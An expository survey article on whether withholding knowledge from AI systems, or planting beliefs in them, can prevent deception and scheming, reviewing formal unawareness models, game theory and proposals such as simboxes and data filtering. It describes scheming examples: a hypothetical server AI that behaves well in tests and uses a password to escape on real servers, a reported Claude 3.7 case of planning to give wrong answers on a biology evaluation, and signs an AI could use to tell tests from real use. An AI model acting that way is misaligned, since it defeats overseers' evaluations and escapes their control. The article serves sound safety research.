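# Keeping an AI Ignorant to Prevent Deception: What Has Been Formally Shown

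## The question and the terms it needs

In AI safety, knowledge restriction means deliberately limiting what an AI system knows by withholding information, blurring it, or removing it after training. Developers have ordinary reasons to do this, such as protecting privacy, and a more speculative one, which is to prevent deception. An AI deceives when it causes someone to believe something false as a means to its own ends. To do that well, it must know who is watching and what effects the lie will have. An AI without that knowledge might be unable to deceive, or might have no reason to try.

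The machine-learning researcher David Krueger asked about this idea on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. In *Is there any rigorous work on using anthropic uncertainty to prevent situational awareness / deception?* he argued that, below some high level of intelligence, an AI probably has no use for scheming unless it can tell exactly where and when it is. Without knowing this, it cannot know what oversight it is under or what its actions will do in the real world. He added that acausal trade, in which agents cooperate without any contact by predicting each other's choices, might invalidate the argument. Krueger found informal proposals to keep AI systems selectively ignorant of their oversight and their effects very promising, but he knew of no rigorous work developing them. The closest work offered in the replies was a paper that one respondent called "vaguely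 related".

### Scheming, situational awareness and self-location

Scheming, or deceptive alignment, is a form of deception in which an AI behaves as its overseer wants during training and testing so that it can pursue other goals later. Suppose that an AI agent maintains a company's servers and finds a password that would let it copy itself to an outside machine. It can report the password or use it. The developer has also built test versions of this situation in which the password does not work. An AI that wants to escape, and can tell the versions apart, will report the password in the test and use it on the real server. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) point out in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* that the test is then worthless, because an aligned AI and a misaligned one both do whatever gets them deployed.

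The knowledge that lets the AI tell the versions apart is part of its situational awareness. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, define this as the skill of identifying which abstract knowledge is relevant to the model itself and to the context it is running in, and applying that knowledge when choosing actions. A model with high situational awareness can use facts about how its supervisors will respond to its behaviour, how people probably trained it and how they might deploy copies of it. Situational awareness comes in degrees and can be measured with behavioural tests, and the term does not imply consciousness. Ngo and colleagues found that a March 2023 version of GPT-4 already scored 85% on questions about topics such as its architecture and training.

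A system can defeat a test with far less than that. Ngo and colleagues recall an experiment in which digital organisms evolved to recognise when they were being evaluated, stopped the unwanted behaviour, and resumed it afterwards. Language models can also reason about the test in words. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an early case in which Claude 3.7 had read that a high biology score would prevent its deployment. It planned to give some wrong answers, but submitted correct ones after considering that the real test might be whether it would do such a thing. Its written reasoning suggests that it chose its answers based on what it thought the test was for.

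Krueger's title refers to anthropic uncertainty, also called self-locating uncertainty, which means not knowing which of several indistinguishable situations one is in. Philosophers distinguish this from ignorance about what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells John Perry's story of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. Lingens reads a biography of himself and a detailed account of the library, but still does not know who or where he is. David Lewis imagined a more extreme case, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, but neither knows which of the two he is.

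The server AI could be in the same position. It might know how many tests the developer runs, what they look like and what share of all such scenes are real, and still be unable to tell whether this one is a test, provided that the scene itself contains no clue. Much of the idea's appeal is that cleverness alone would not tell the AI which kind of scene it is in, even though a cleverer AI would understand the general facts better.

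### Unsure, mistaken or unaware

"Keeping the AI ignorant" can describe three different states, which proposals often fail to distinguish. The server AI is unsure if it considers the possibility of a test and gives it a probability between zero and one. It is mistaken if it is confident and wrong, for instance if it is certain that the server is real when the developer built it as a test. It is unaware if it never considers the possibility of a test. Krueger distinguished fooling an AI from "just keeping it ignorant" in an exchange under his question.

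A misaligned AI behaves differently in each state. If it is unsure whether it is being tested, it has to weigh the chance of escaping against the chance of exposing itself, so it may not use the password even on a real server. If it mistakes a test for the real server, it uses the password and exposes itself, but if it mistakes the real server for a test, it reports the password for as long as it stays mistaken. An AI that is unaware of tests also exposes itself in one, but it uses the password on the real server too, because it doesn't consider that it might be in a test. A developer who wants good behaviour in real use may therefore want a different kind of ignorance from one who wants to catch bad models before release.

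Economists and logicians have worked for decades on the boundary between these states, which is easy to draw in the wrong place. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) sets out the usual distinction. An uncertain agent can conceive of an event without knowing whether it obtains, while for an unaware agent the event is not even "present to mind". One prominent tradition defines an agent as unaware of something if it does not know it and also does not know that it does not know it. In a test that it takes for real use, the server AI does not know that the server is real, because the server isn't. It also doesn't know that it lacks this knowledge, because it believes that it has it. The definition therefore counts it as unaware of the possibility that the server is real, even though it believes that the server is real. Holliday makes the same objection with an investor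 who wrongly believes that a firm is profitable, and concludes that awareness needs its own definition. He defines it as a grasp of a yes-or-no question.

Schipper's *Awareness* (2014) lists symmetry among the standard properties of awareness, meaning that anyone who can think that something is so can also think that it is not so. Under this principle, an AI that cannot entertain "this is a test" cannot entertain "this is not a test" either. A developer can therefore keep an AI unaware of tests or convince it that it is not being tested, but cannot do both.

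Being unaware of something is different from giving it probability zero, and Schipper's *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* shows that we can distinguish the two by observing choices. His example concerns contracts for the sale of a firm, but it also applies to the server. Suppose an AI is offered three deals. The first has no penalty, the second has a small penalty if this is a test, and the third has the same penalty if this is not a test. An AI that is certain the server is real will be indifferent between the first two and refuse the third. Only an AI that has neither possibility in mind will be indifferent among all three, because no one can give probability zero to both an event and its negation. The experiment has a weakness when used on a language model, because the offer has to mention tests, and reading it may make the model aware of them. Schipper considers cases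 where facing a choice changes what the decision-maker is aware of, and in those cases choices reveal very little.

How easily a model could start thinking about tests depends on why it wasn't already doing so. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, distinguish failing to attend to something, lacking the concepts to conceive of it, and being unable to process it. A model that has read thousands of papers about AI evaluation but isn't thinking about them is unaware only in the first sense, and one word in a prompt could change that. A model whose training data never described tests might lack the concept, and this kind of ignorance is harder to undo but also much harder to bring about. A model that has the concept and all the clues but can't work through them in the time it has is unaware in the third sense, and more computing power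 could change that.

Unawareness also needs its own mathematics. The standard picture of uncertainty is a set of possible states of the world, together with a rule for which states the agent cannot exclude. Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in 1998 that this picture leaves no room for unawareness under four plausible conditions, and Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, gives a one-line proof. The conditions are these:

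- An agent that is unaware of an event does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
- No agent ever knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- An agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- Every agent knows whatever holds in all states.

Suppose that the server AI is unaware of the test. Then it is unaware of its own unawareness, and so it does not know that it does not know of that unawareness. But no agent ever knows of such unawareness, in any state. That fact holds in all states, so the AI does know it, which is a contradiction. Writing K for knowing, U for being unaware, S for the set of all states and ∅ for the empty set, the argument runs:

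U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

Fritz and Lederman reply that the conditions need to hold only in states that represent situations the modeller wants to describe, not in states included only to specify what the agent fails to know. They give a three-state model in which the conditions hold where they need to and the agent is still unaware of something. Holliday avoids the problem by slightly weakening one condition. So formal models of unawareness exist, but a theorem about an AI that is unsure whether it is in a test does not automatically cover an AI that never thinks of tests.

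### Information sets

A game tree shows who moves when, which moves they have and what each player receives at the end. In a simple example, chance or the developer first picks between a test and real use, which lead to nodes marked "test" and "real". At either node, the AI can report the password or use it. In game theory's standard notation, a dashed line joins the two nodes to show the AI's uncertainty. The line marks an information set, a group of decision points that the player cannot tell apart.

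Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, take their exact definition of an information set from a textbook by Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein. An information set is one cell in a partition of all the points at which a player moves, and every point in a cell must offer the same moves. If the real server accepted a command that the test server lacked, the AI could tell which server it was on from the commands available.

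Without the dashed line, the AI makes a separate choice at each node, and one of its strategies is to scheme by reporting the password in the test and using it on the real server. With the line, the AI makes a single choice for both nodes (it may randomise, but with the same odds at each), so the scheming strategy no longer exists, even though the AI's goals are unchanged and it has not been punished. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that safety testing of AI agents in simulated environments already depends on the assumption that the agent cannot tell simulation from reality. In practice the same AI is often tested first and put to real use later, so keeping the line in place also means restricting its memory, as Chen and colleagues do in their model.

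The dashed line usually means that the player considers every point on it possible. Halpern and Rêgo warn that this reading fails for an unaware player, who cannot consider a possibility that has never come to mind. They instead read an information set as the points at which the player has received the same signals. The dashed line then joins the two nodes whether the AI is unsure or unaware, so the tree alone does not show which kind of AI is playing. For the unaware AI, the modeller has to draw another tree that shows the game as the AI sees it, without the "test" branch.

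The missing branch can change which move is rational. In a small game from Halpern and Rêgo, player A can stop, which gives each player a payoff of 1, or pass the move to player B, who has two replies. One reply leaves A with nothing. In one equilibrium, A passes because B will choose the other reply. If A is unaware of that reply, A stops instead.

### What a developer might withhold

So far the server AI has lacked one piece of knowledge, whether it is in a test. Krueger's two items add to that, and economic work on communication suggests another. A developer might withhold:

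- Where the AI is: whether this server is real or a test, and which copy or which run this is.
- How people oversee it: whether anybody reads the logs, what they look for and what they would do about it.
- What its actions cause: whether the password still works, and what would follow if it did.
- The facts it reports on: if the company asks which of its servers have weak spots, the AI cannot knowingly hide one that it has not found.

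An AI can know one of these things without knowing the others. It may be certain that the server is real but not know whether anyone reads the logs, or it may know the monitoring system in detail but not know whether the password still opens anything. Location does give some information about the others, since an action in a test does not have the effects it would have on a real server, and this is presumably why Krueger began with it. But a proof about hiding only the AI's location does not cover an AI that already knows it is in real use and wonders who is watching.

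### What counts as rigorous

Much writing on scheming is informal. Ngo and colleagues call their own arguments "pre-formal" and hold that such analysis, though it calls for caution, is crucial before severe risks materialise. That is a fair case for informal argument, but Krueger was asking for the formal work that comes next. A rigorous answer to him needs a model that defines the players, their moves and their goals. It must state exactly what the AI does not know, and in which of the three senses, and prove a result about how the AI then behaves. Its assumptions must also be ones that somebody could check in a real system.

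The last requirement ties the mathematics to the real problem. Chen and colleagues, for example, assume in their basic model that the AI knows the structure of the game but not its current place in it. The dashed line between "test" and "real" in the drawing represents this ignorance. The modeller assumes it, but a developer can check for it in a real model by showing the model matched test and real scenes and counting how often it tells them apart.

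## Informal proposals for keeping an AI ignorant

Some proposals for keeping an AI ignorant restrict the data it learns from or leave one subject out of its model of the world. A few instead give the AI a belief intended to keep it honest. Nearly all of them appeared in books, blog posts or talks, with an argument in words and no formal model. Each assumes at least one step in the argument from "the AI lacks this knowledge" to "the AI will not deceive".

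### Narrow data

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early statement of the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He divides methods for controlling a highly capable AI into those that shape its goals and those that limit what it can do. One way to limit an AI is "stunting", or running it on slow hardware, giving it little memory or restricting its data. John Danaher, in an account written for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, illustrates restricted data with an AI that processes only facts about peptide chemistry. Such an AI would presumably know too little about people to deceive them, or even to know that they could switch it off.

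Bostrom himself had doubts about stunting an AI, because too much stunting leaves developers with ordinary software and too little lets the AI overcome its handicap. A dataset that looks narrow may also contain a lot of information. Records of peptide experiments, for instance, reflect the instruments used and the diseases researchers hoped to treat. Danaher adds, following Bostrom, that a sufficiently intelligent AI might work out a lot by deduction alone.

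Bostrom's proposal needs a level of ignorance that is both safe and useful, and he gives no reason to think one exists. A discussion under *Superintelligence 13* (2014), part of an online reading group on his book, illustrates how hard it is to find one. One participant proposed forbidding subjects such as weapons, genetics, chip design and programming languages, and using a second system to censor the AI's inputs and thoughts. He thought that if such an AI escaped onto the internet, it would need several weeks to learn hacking. Another replied that understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence, so the AI could build something like a program in its own memory without ever having seen one.

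### Leaving people out

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant would withhold knowledge of human beings in particular. *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) gives the example of an AI that designs a city's transit system. The developers run it on invented city data, inspect the designs and decide whether to trust it with the real city. If the AI knows nothing about people, it cannot have aimed at the developers' approval, so a design that looks good to them probably is good. An AI with a detailed model of what people approve of may have found a design that only looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this AI to a student who revises from past exam papers instead of the material, which makes the exam mark a poorer guide to what the student knows.

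Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of the AI's designs are good and that all the good ones pass inspection. If one in ten bad designs passes by luck, about 91% of the designs that pass are good. If the AI knows enough about the inspectors to get eight in ten bad designs past them, that figure falls to about 56%.

The same reasoning applies to deception more generally. An AI can better hide its activities or manipulate its overseers if it knows which mistakes people make and which loopholes they overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a bug alone could cause a system with an accurate model of people to use that model against them. They suggest that an AI trained in a virtual environment is much less likely to develop such a model than one trained on human text and video.

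Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a task such as designing a transit system is hard to describe without telling the AI something about people, and that even abstract puzzles carry information about whoever set them. Also, each time developers reject a flawed design and repair the system, they favour systems whose flaws they fail to spot, although Kumar and Garrabrant think this effect is weaker than an AI's own search for approval. They recommend modelling humans either very well or not at all. But if every useful task leaks some information, "not at all" may not be possible, and they do not say how much an AI can know about people before inspections stop being reliable.

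### Leaving the AI out of its own picture

*The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019), which Steven Byrnes labelled preliminary brainstorming, proposes an AI that could know a great deal about people without knowing that it exists. The AI would be an oracle, meaning that it only answers questions. It would learn to predict data from the internet and so build a model of the world in which it has no special place. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might learn from the news that somebody was running an AI project on that machine, but it would never conclude that it was that project. To get a cure for cancer, the developers would ask it for the most likely course of events in which somebody discovers one within ten years, and then test the treatment themselves.

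Byrnes argued that a system that doesn't know it can affect the world cannot choose its answers for their effects, and so cannot deceive. He expected this ignorance to last because no amount of third-person information would give the system a first-person perspective. The reasoning resembles the case of Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library who can read his own biography without realizing it is about him. Programmers would enforce the ignorance by marking some variables as part of the world-model and others as self-knowledge, and keeping the two apart.

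Byrnes himself noted that once newspapers report on the oracle, it will appear in its own world-model as one more object. If it then predicted, for whatever reason, that the machine in Mexico would give people manipulative advice, it would output that advice as its prediction. Byrnes thought this error very unlikely, and would avoid it by asking only about worlds without AI oracles.

Readers challenged Byrnes on two points. One agreed that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe but said that nobody knows how to build one. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so training for prediction could well produce self-knowledge. This reader thought that Byrnes's example of a self-unaware system, a descendant of the language model GPT-2, could easily become self-aware. Another reader pointed out that evolution has no model of itself and yet does things that look like preserving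 itself and acquiring resources. If that comparison is fair, a system can pursue an end without knowing that it exists, which Byrnes had assumed was impossible.

Within weeks, in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019), Byrnes called self-unawareness "entirely unnecessary" for a safe oracle. He suspected that it would make the world-model worse, because a system benefits from knowing how it came to believe something. He later added a note that he was no longer excited about this line of work.

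### Censored worlds and filtered text

Jacob Cannell would withhold nearly everything about the modern world from an AI. In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), he proposes testing AI designs in a "simbox", a simulated world whose inhabitants live and die without learning that there is anything outside. Technology there is primitive, and a system of magic replaces modern technology so that developers can see how inventive the agents are without teaching them about computers. The agents have no words for computation or simulation, and in the riskiest cases only a score leaves the simbox. Cannell thinks that even a brilliant agent would be harmless under these conditions because a mind's abilities depend on its data, so a genius raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become a Plato.

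The tests are meant to find out which designs produce altruistic agents, and agents that are unaware of the tests have no reason to fake altruism. Cannell worries more about religion than about escape because an agent that expects a reward in the afterlife will behave well whether or not it cares about anybody, so the developers will learn little from watching it. He would therefore give these worlds belief systems that contain no divine judgement, or in which the gods judge by arbitrary rules unrelated to altruism. But he observes that human cultures have repeatedly invented judgement after death, and he finds only a few exceptions, such as Confucianism.

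Cannell's plan ends with a further training run on real-world data, using a design that did well in the simbox. The resulting agent will know about computers, tests and its own situation. He hopes that many runs of growing complexity will reveal patterns that let developers predict its behavior. But a design that produces altruists when agents have nothing to gain from faking altruism might produce fakers once they do, and tests on ignorant agents alone cannot rule this out.

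Deleting documents from a language model's training text takes much less work than building a simulated world. The argument for it is that much of the situational awareness a scheming model needs, including how its overseers might inspect its internal workings, comes from text found in a few places on the internet. The crudest filter would remove the main AI alignment forums and all machine-learning papers. A narrower one would remove only documents about the model's own workings and about methods for catching misaligned models.

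One drawback of filtering is that developers want AI systems to help with alignment research, and a system that has never read any will be bad at it. Developers could first train a model without this material, check that it is safe, and only then teach it the subject, while still withholding the exact protocols of their tests. But this has the same gap as Cannell's plan, because a model that passed the check while ignorant may act differently once it knows more. The case for filtering also depends on two guesses. The first is that models would lose little general ability, since the deleted text is a tiny share of the trillions of words they train on. The second is that models could not work out the deleted information from the text that remains.

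### Giving the AI a belief

If the deleted text proved too valuable to lose, developers could replace it with plausible but subtly wrong material, though this would be deceiving the model rather than withholding information from it. Owain Evans, who studies how language models reason, suggested in the talk *Deluding AIs* (2025) that developers might control a model better by training it on data that support false beliefs they have chosen, including false beliefs about how the model is overseen.

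In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes training AI systems in a far more elaborate belief, called Simulation Theology. It holds that our universe is a simulation, and that whoever runs it sees everything and wants training data from human lives, much as engineers train robots in simulated worlds. If humanity died out, or an AI took control of how people live, the data would lose their value and the simulator might end the run, and the AI with it. An AI that believed this would see no point in deceiving anybody and would have a stake in human welfare.

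Bostrom had described a related idea, called "anthropic capture", in which an AI that suspects it is in a simulation behaves as it expects the simulators to reward. Simulation Theology specifies what the simulation is for, because believing that one is in a simulation does not by itself favour kindness. Habdank cites the economist Robin Hanson's argument that people who might be living in a simulation should live more for today and care less about others.

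Cannell wants to keep an AI from thinking about a judge in order to find out what the AI is like, while Habdank wants it to believe in that same kind of judge so that it will behave. A developer who succeeded with Simulation Theology would find it harder to learn what the AI would do without that belief.

Habdank writes the deterrent as an inequality. Let p be the probability that the AI gives to the worldview, q the probability that a harmful plan would provoke the simulator, L the value that the AI places on the run's continuing, and G what it expects to gain from the plan. The plan is irrational for the AI whenever

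pqL > G

If L = 100, G = 5 and the AI gives the worldview a 50% probability, the plan stops being worthwhile once q exceeds 10%. If the AI gives the worldview a 10% probability, q has to exceed 50%. Habdank argues that the AI must be cautious because it cannot see how much harm the simulator tolerates and so cannot know q. But not knowing q is no reason to think it is high. By Habdank's own account, the simulator has already tolerated all the harm in human history, and an AI could take that as evidence that q is small.

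He calls the tenets "postulates, not theorems" and proposes experiments to test whether models come to believe them and behave better as a result. He also acknowledges that the most misaligned systems may be the least receptive, or may only pretend to believe them.

### What an AI can work out for itself

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, raised a general objection in reply to Krueger's question. He expected that if developers controlled an AI by fooling it about something, and the AI kept getting smarter, the scheme would "fail suddenly and silently" when the AI stopped being fooled. Krueger replied that he meant keeping the AI ignorant, which need not involve fooling it. He thought this could work up to very high levels of capability, perhaps indefinitely, since intelligence does not let anyone create information "from thin air".

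Krueger is right about information that is absent from everything the AI receives. Suppose that the developer tosses a coin to decide whether to put the server AI on a real server or in a test, and that nothing the AI ever sees depends on how the coin fell. Bayes's rule gives the odds that the AI should assign after looking at its evidence:

P(real | evidence) / P(test | evidence) = [P(real) / P(test)] × [P(evidence | real) / P(evidence | test)]

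The evidence is equally likely on a real server and in a test, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even with more computing power. The AI also holds no false belief that it could discover.

The reply fails for anything that the AI can infer. If real servers have more irregular traffic than test servers, the last factor is no longer 1, and a stronger model finds the pattern that a weak one overlooks. Kokotajlo's objection then applies to ignorance as well as to fooling, because the AI may put the clues together at any time and has no reason to announce it. The same objection applies to facts that follow logically from what the AI already knows but take a lot of computing to derive.

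Few of the proposals hide anything as thoroughly as the coin toss does. Even careful people leave more in their data than they intend. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* had worked for a company that sold advertising data and removed enough personal details from its records to meet the European legal standard. The company later found that it could still narrow any record down to about three people. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008), a more extreme example, scientists receive a stream of bits from outside their universe, find regularities in it, and start devising theories of the physics that might produce them. The story is fiction, so it doesn't show how much data such an inference would need.

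An AI that can recognise the real world may not need to recognise tests. *Distinguishing test from training* (Nate Soares, 2022) lists some signs an AI could use. The real world is large enough to explain how the AI came to exist. It also contains far more computing power than the AI has, which the AI could confirm by experimenting on fluids, for example. And if the AI traded very well on a stock market, it might see a billion trades that reflect human intelligence in response, which its operators could hardly fake. An AI that behaved well until it saw such a sign would pass every test that lacked one. To prevent this, a developer would have to keep the signs out of real use too, but an AI barred from trading or experimenting is less useful.

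Cannell's remarks on religion point to another limit. Krueger's argument is about whether an AI can find out if it is in a test, and leaves open whether the AI will consider the possibility. People have often believed that a higher power was judging them, without any data from outside their world. If the evidence really is absent, an AI can stay unsure forever about whether it is in a test, but it may still think of the possibility.

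Kokotajlo mentioned one kind of scheme that does not involve fooling the AI. Humanity could try to ensure that an early superintelligence really might be in a simulation, by having future aligned superintelligences run simulations that it could not tell from reality. He added that "two can play at that game". A misaligned superintelligence could presumably run simulations that reward the opposite behaviour. He regarded this as a special case of acausal trade and expected it to be confusing.

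### False beliefs among true ones

If developers instil a false belief in an AI, the other things it knows can expose that belief as false. *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of an AI trained to believe that the Earth is flat. A dataset in which only flat-earthers discuss the subject might be enough for an immature system. But the Earth's shape affects how ships look on the horizon and how long shadows are in different cities, and Eratosthenes used shadows to calculate its circumference more than two thousand years ago. To protect the false belief, developers would have to keep the AI from learning about trigonometry, tides and hurricanes, which would severely limit its abilities. A more capable AI is also better at noticing that two of its beliefs conflict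 and working out why.

Suppose the server AI believes that nobody reads its logs. The company pays for software to store them, employs people with "monitoring" in their job titles, and fixed a fault last week within minutes of it appearing in the logs. The AI could explain away any one of these facts, but the hypothesis that somebody reads the logs accounts for all of them. Evans has a similar worry, and adds that a model might recognise the planted data as fake because it comes from a dubious source. He thinks much depends on how much written reasoning the model needs to reach such a conclusion, because developers can read that reasoning and step in.

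The objection has less force for facts with few connections. Whether somebody read one log file last Tuesday has almost no bearing on anything else, whereas the shape of the Earth bears on thousands of other things. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a very capable mind with one stubborn false belief is possible in principle, and deny only that anything like today's methods could produce one. Their argument also does not apply to an AI that is merely unsure whether it is in a test.

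Habdank tries to avoid contradictions by requiring that Simulation Theology conflict with nothing known. But then the evidence gives an AI no particular reason to believe it either. He conjectures that models will find it more plausible because their training data contains so much about simulations and robot training. If they don't, p is small and the deterrent is weak.

### The proposals compared

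| Proposal | What the AI lacks or believes | Means | Why it should not deceive | Step taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's stunting | Lacks knowledge outside a narrow field | Restricted data, memory or hardware | It knows too little about people | Some level of ignorance is both safe and useful |
| *Thoughts on Human Models* | Lacks knowledge of how people think and judge | Training in virtual environments | It cannot aim at looking good | Useful tasks reveal little enough about people |
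| *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* | Does not know that it exists | Keeping self-knowledge out of the world-model | It cannot choose answers for their effects | Training for prediction produces no self-model |
| *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* | Does not know that its world is a simulation | Upbringing in a low-technology world | It sees no test to fake | A design that is safe in ignorance stays safe with knowledge |
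| Filtered training text | Lacks knowledge of training, testing and inspection | Deleting documents | It cannot predict countermeasures | The remaining text does not give them away |
| Evans's deluded AIs | Believes chosen falsehoods | Training on edited or fake data | It misjudges its situation in a way that helps its overseers | The model does not notice the contradictions |
| Habdank's Simulation Theology | Believes that an all-seeing simulator needs humanity | Training in a worldview | It expects deception to gain nothing | The belief takes hold, and the AI thinks punishment likely enough |

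## What an AI must know in order to deceive

Most proposals for keeping an AI ignorant rest on one argument, which their proponents rarely write out in full:

1. An AI that deceives in the worrying way does so because it expects deception to serve its goals.
2. To form that expectation, it needs certain knowledge, such as that people are judging it.
3. Developers can withhold that knowledge.
4. Therefore, the AI will not deceive.

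(Simulation Theology is an exception, because it tries to persuade the AI that it will not gain from deceiving people.) Whether developers can withhold the knowledge depends on the model and the facts in question. But the first two steps could fail even if developers could hide anything they liked, because an AI might mislead people without expecting anything, or might need so little knowledge that hiding the rest makes no difference.

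### Deception as a move in a game

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception in 2023, using structural causal games. These are diagrams in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects, and each variable is a chance event, a player's decision or a payoff. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition φ if:

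- S intentionally causes T's decision,
- T believes φ, and φ is false, and
- S does not believe φ.

Their example is a war game. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and its opponent sees this before deciding whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent does not attack. It also gets 1 point for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

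Suppose the opponent attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller then gets 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating, so it defends. A strong signaller defends too. The opponent benefits from not attacking defenders, because nine in ten of them are strong. Neither side can gain by changing its strategy, and weak signallers deceive the opponent about how strong they are.

The definition describes belief and intention in terms of behaviour, so applying it doesn't require looking inside the agent. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. The opponent treats the weak signaller as it would a strong one, and would have attacked if it had seen the weakness, so it believes that the signaller is strong. An agent intends an outcome if, roughly, it would be willing to switch policies once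 that outcome was guaranteed. A weak signaller would retreat and collect 3 points if the opponent were certain not to attack, so when it defends, it intends to prevent an attack.

The server AI fits the definition when it wants to escape, recognises a test and reports the password. The developer falsely believes that the AI is harmless, and the AI does not share that belief. The AI also reports the password to get the developer to deploy it. If deployment were guaranteed, it would have no need to report anything.

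An AI that plans its deception needs knowledge mainly to meet the condition on intention. It must choose its report to influence the developer's decision, so it must have some idea that there is a decision and that the report affects it. The condition on the deceiver's own beliefs requires much less. S must not believe φ, but it doesn't have to know that φ is false or know anything else about φ, so an AI can deceive people about things it knows nothing about. Read literally, the definition implies that even the signaller in the war game has no belief about its own strength, because it defends whichever type it observes.

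### Lies, bluffs and honest mistakes

Logicians separate these cases by what the speaker believes. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, reviews several definitions of lying and prefers one that Chiaki Sakama and colleagues gave in 2010:

C<sub>ij</sub> p ∧ B<sub>i</sub> ¬p ∧ I<sub>i</sub> B<sub>j</sub> p

An agent i lies to j if i tells j that p, believes that p is false, and intends j to believe p. Deception differs from lying in that it has to succeed and doesn't require a statement. If the speaker has no belief about p but still wants the listener to believe it, Sakama and colleagues call the statement intentional bullshit. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch, 2011) leaves out intention and calls a statement a lie if the speaker believes it is false, a bluff if the speaker is uncertain, and truthful if the speaker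 believes it, even when it is wrong. Van Ditmarsch considers also requiring a liar to think that the listener might believe the lie, but drops the idea because a speaker may not know whether this is so. On his account, an AI can lie without knowing anything about its audience, though it may need some knowledge of them to lie convincingly.

Suppose the company asks the server AI whether the server has weak spots, and the AI wrongly says no. The AI is lying if it knows of one, bluffing if it has no idea, and honestly mistaken if it looked carefully and found none. Keeping the AI from learning about weak spots rules out the lie but not the bluff, which Ward's definition counts as deception if the AI makes it to influence the company and the company believes it. This kind of ignorance therefore prevents deception only if the AI also admits what it does not know.

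The company is equally misinformed in all three cases, but it needs different remedies. Telling the AI about the weak spot will correct an honest mistake but not a lie, because an AI that lied already knew about it. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, proposes using outward signs to distinguish strategic falsehoods from errors. An AI is more likely to tell a strategic falsehood the more useful it is to the AI, repeats it in similar situations, and benefits from how it changes what people believe and do. None of these signs shows what the AI believes. Rewarding an AI for reporting that servers are secure may produce one that genuinely fails to notice weak spots, and its errors would show the same signs.

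### What a schemer has to know

Scheming is the form of deception that Krueger and most of the proposals have in mind. Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give three conditions that a trained system must meet before it can be deceptively aligned:

- It has an objective that extends past the next time training modifies it.
- It can model the fact that training selects it for some objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
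- It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, because training ends or because of something it does itself.

A system without a lasting objective has no reason to care how training changes it, so it pursues its own ends openly. A system that does not know training is selecting on its behaviour does the same, because it sees no reason to give up anything now for a later gain. If a system expects the threat of being changed to last forever, it gains nothing by pretending for a while. Taking away this knowledge can therefore stop the pretence, but the objective remains. The system then misbehaves openly, which helps developers during training but can do harm in real use.

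Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot on a small grid. The developers want it to go to corner A, but it wants to go to corner B. It runs five times, the first two in training. If it goes to B in training, the developers' algorithm permanently changes its goal to A. A robot that knows all this goes to A twice and then to B three times. If it went to B from the start, it would get there only once.

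A small change to the example shows what the knowledge is worth. Suppose that the robot knows the rules but cannot tell one run from another, so that it has to go to B with the same probability b every time. Its expected number of visits to B is

b + (1 − b)b + 3b(1 − b)²

This reaches its maximum of about 1.13 visits at b = 5/9, compared with three for the robot that can tell the runs apart. The robot that can't tell them apart also goes to B at least once during training about 80% of the time. In this example, knowing the rules helps the robot little unless it also knows which run it is in.

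Other knowledge matters less than people who propose keeping an AI ignorant tend to assume. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) lists three requirements. The AI must have situational awareness, including an understanding of what its training rewards. It must care about what happens after the episode, the period over which training directly pressures it to do well. And it must believe that scoring well now will bring more power later, to itself or to other AIs. Kovařík and colleagues add that it must be able to reason strategically.

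Carlsmith divides the knowledge an AI might need for scheming into general information about the world and self-locating information, such as which laboratory is training it and when. He doubts that scheming requires much self-locating information. An AI could conclude that, whoever it is and whatever the date, it will probably do best by scoring well now and seeking power later. It would not need to know which server it was running on or exactly how its developers calculate the reward.

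A schemer also doesn't need to know that it has developers. Hubinger and colleagues note that it only has to model the pressure on it, not infer what applies that pressure. It can also be wrong in expecting the threat to end, and it can be far from certain. Suppose that misbehaving now is worth 5 to an AI, and a later opportunity is worth 100. If the AI thinks that behaving well gives it even a 10% chance of that opportunity, it expects 10 from waiting, so it will wait.

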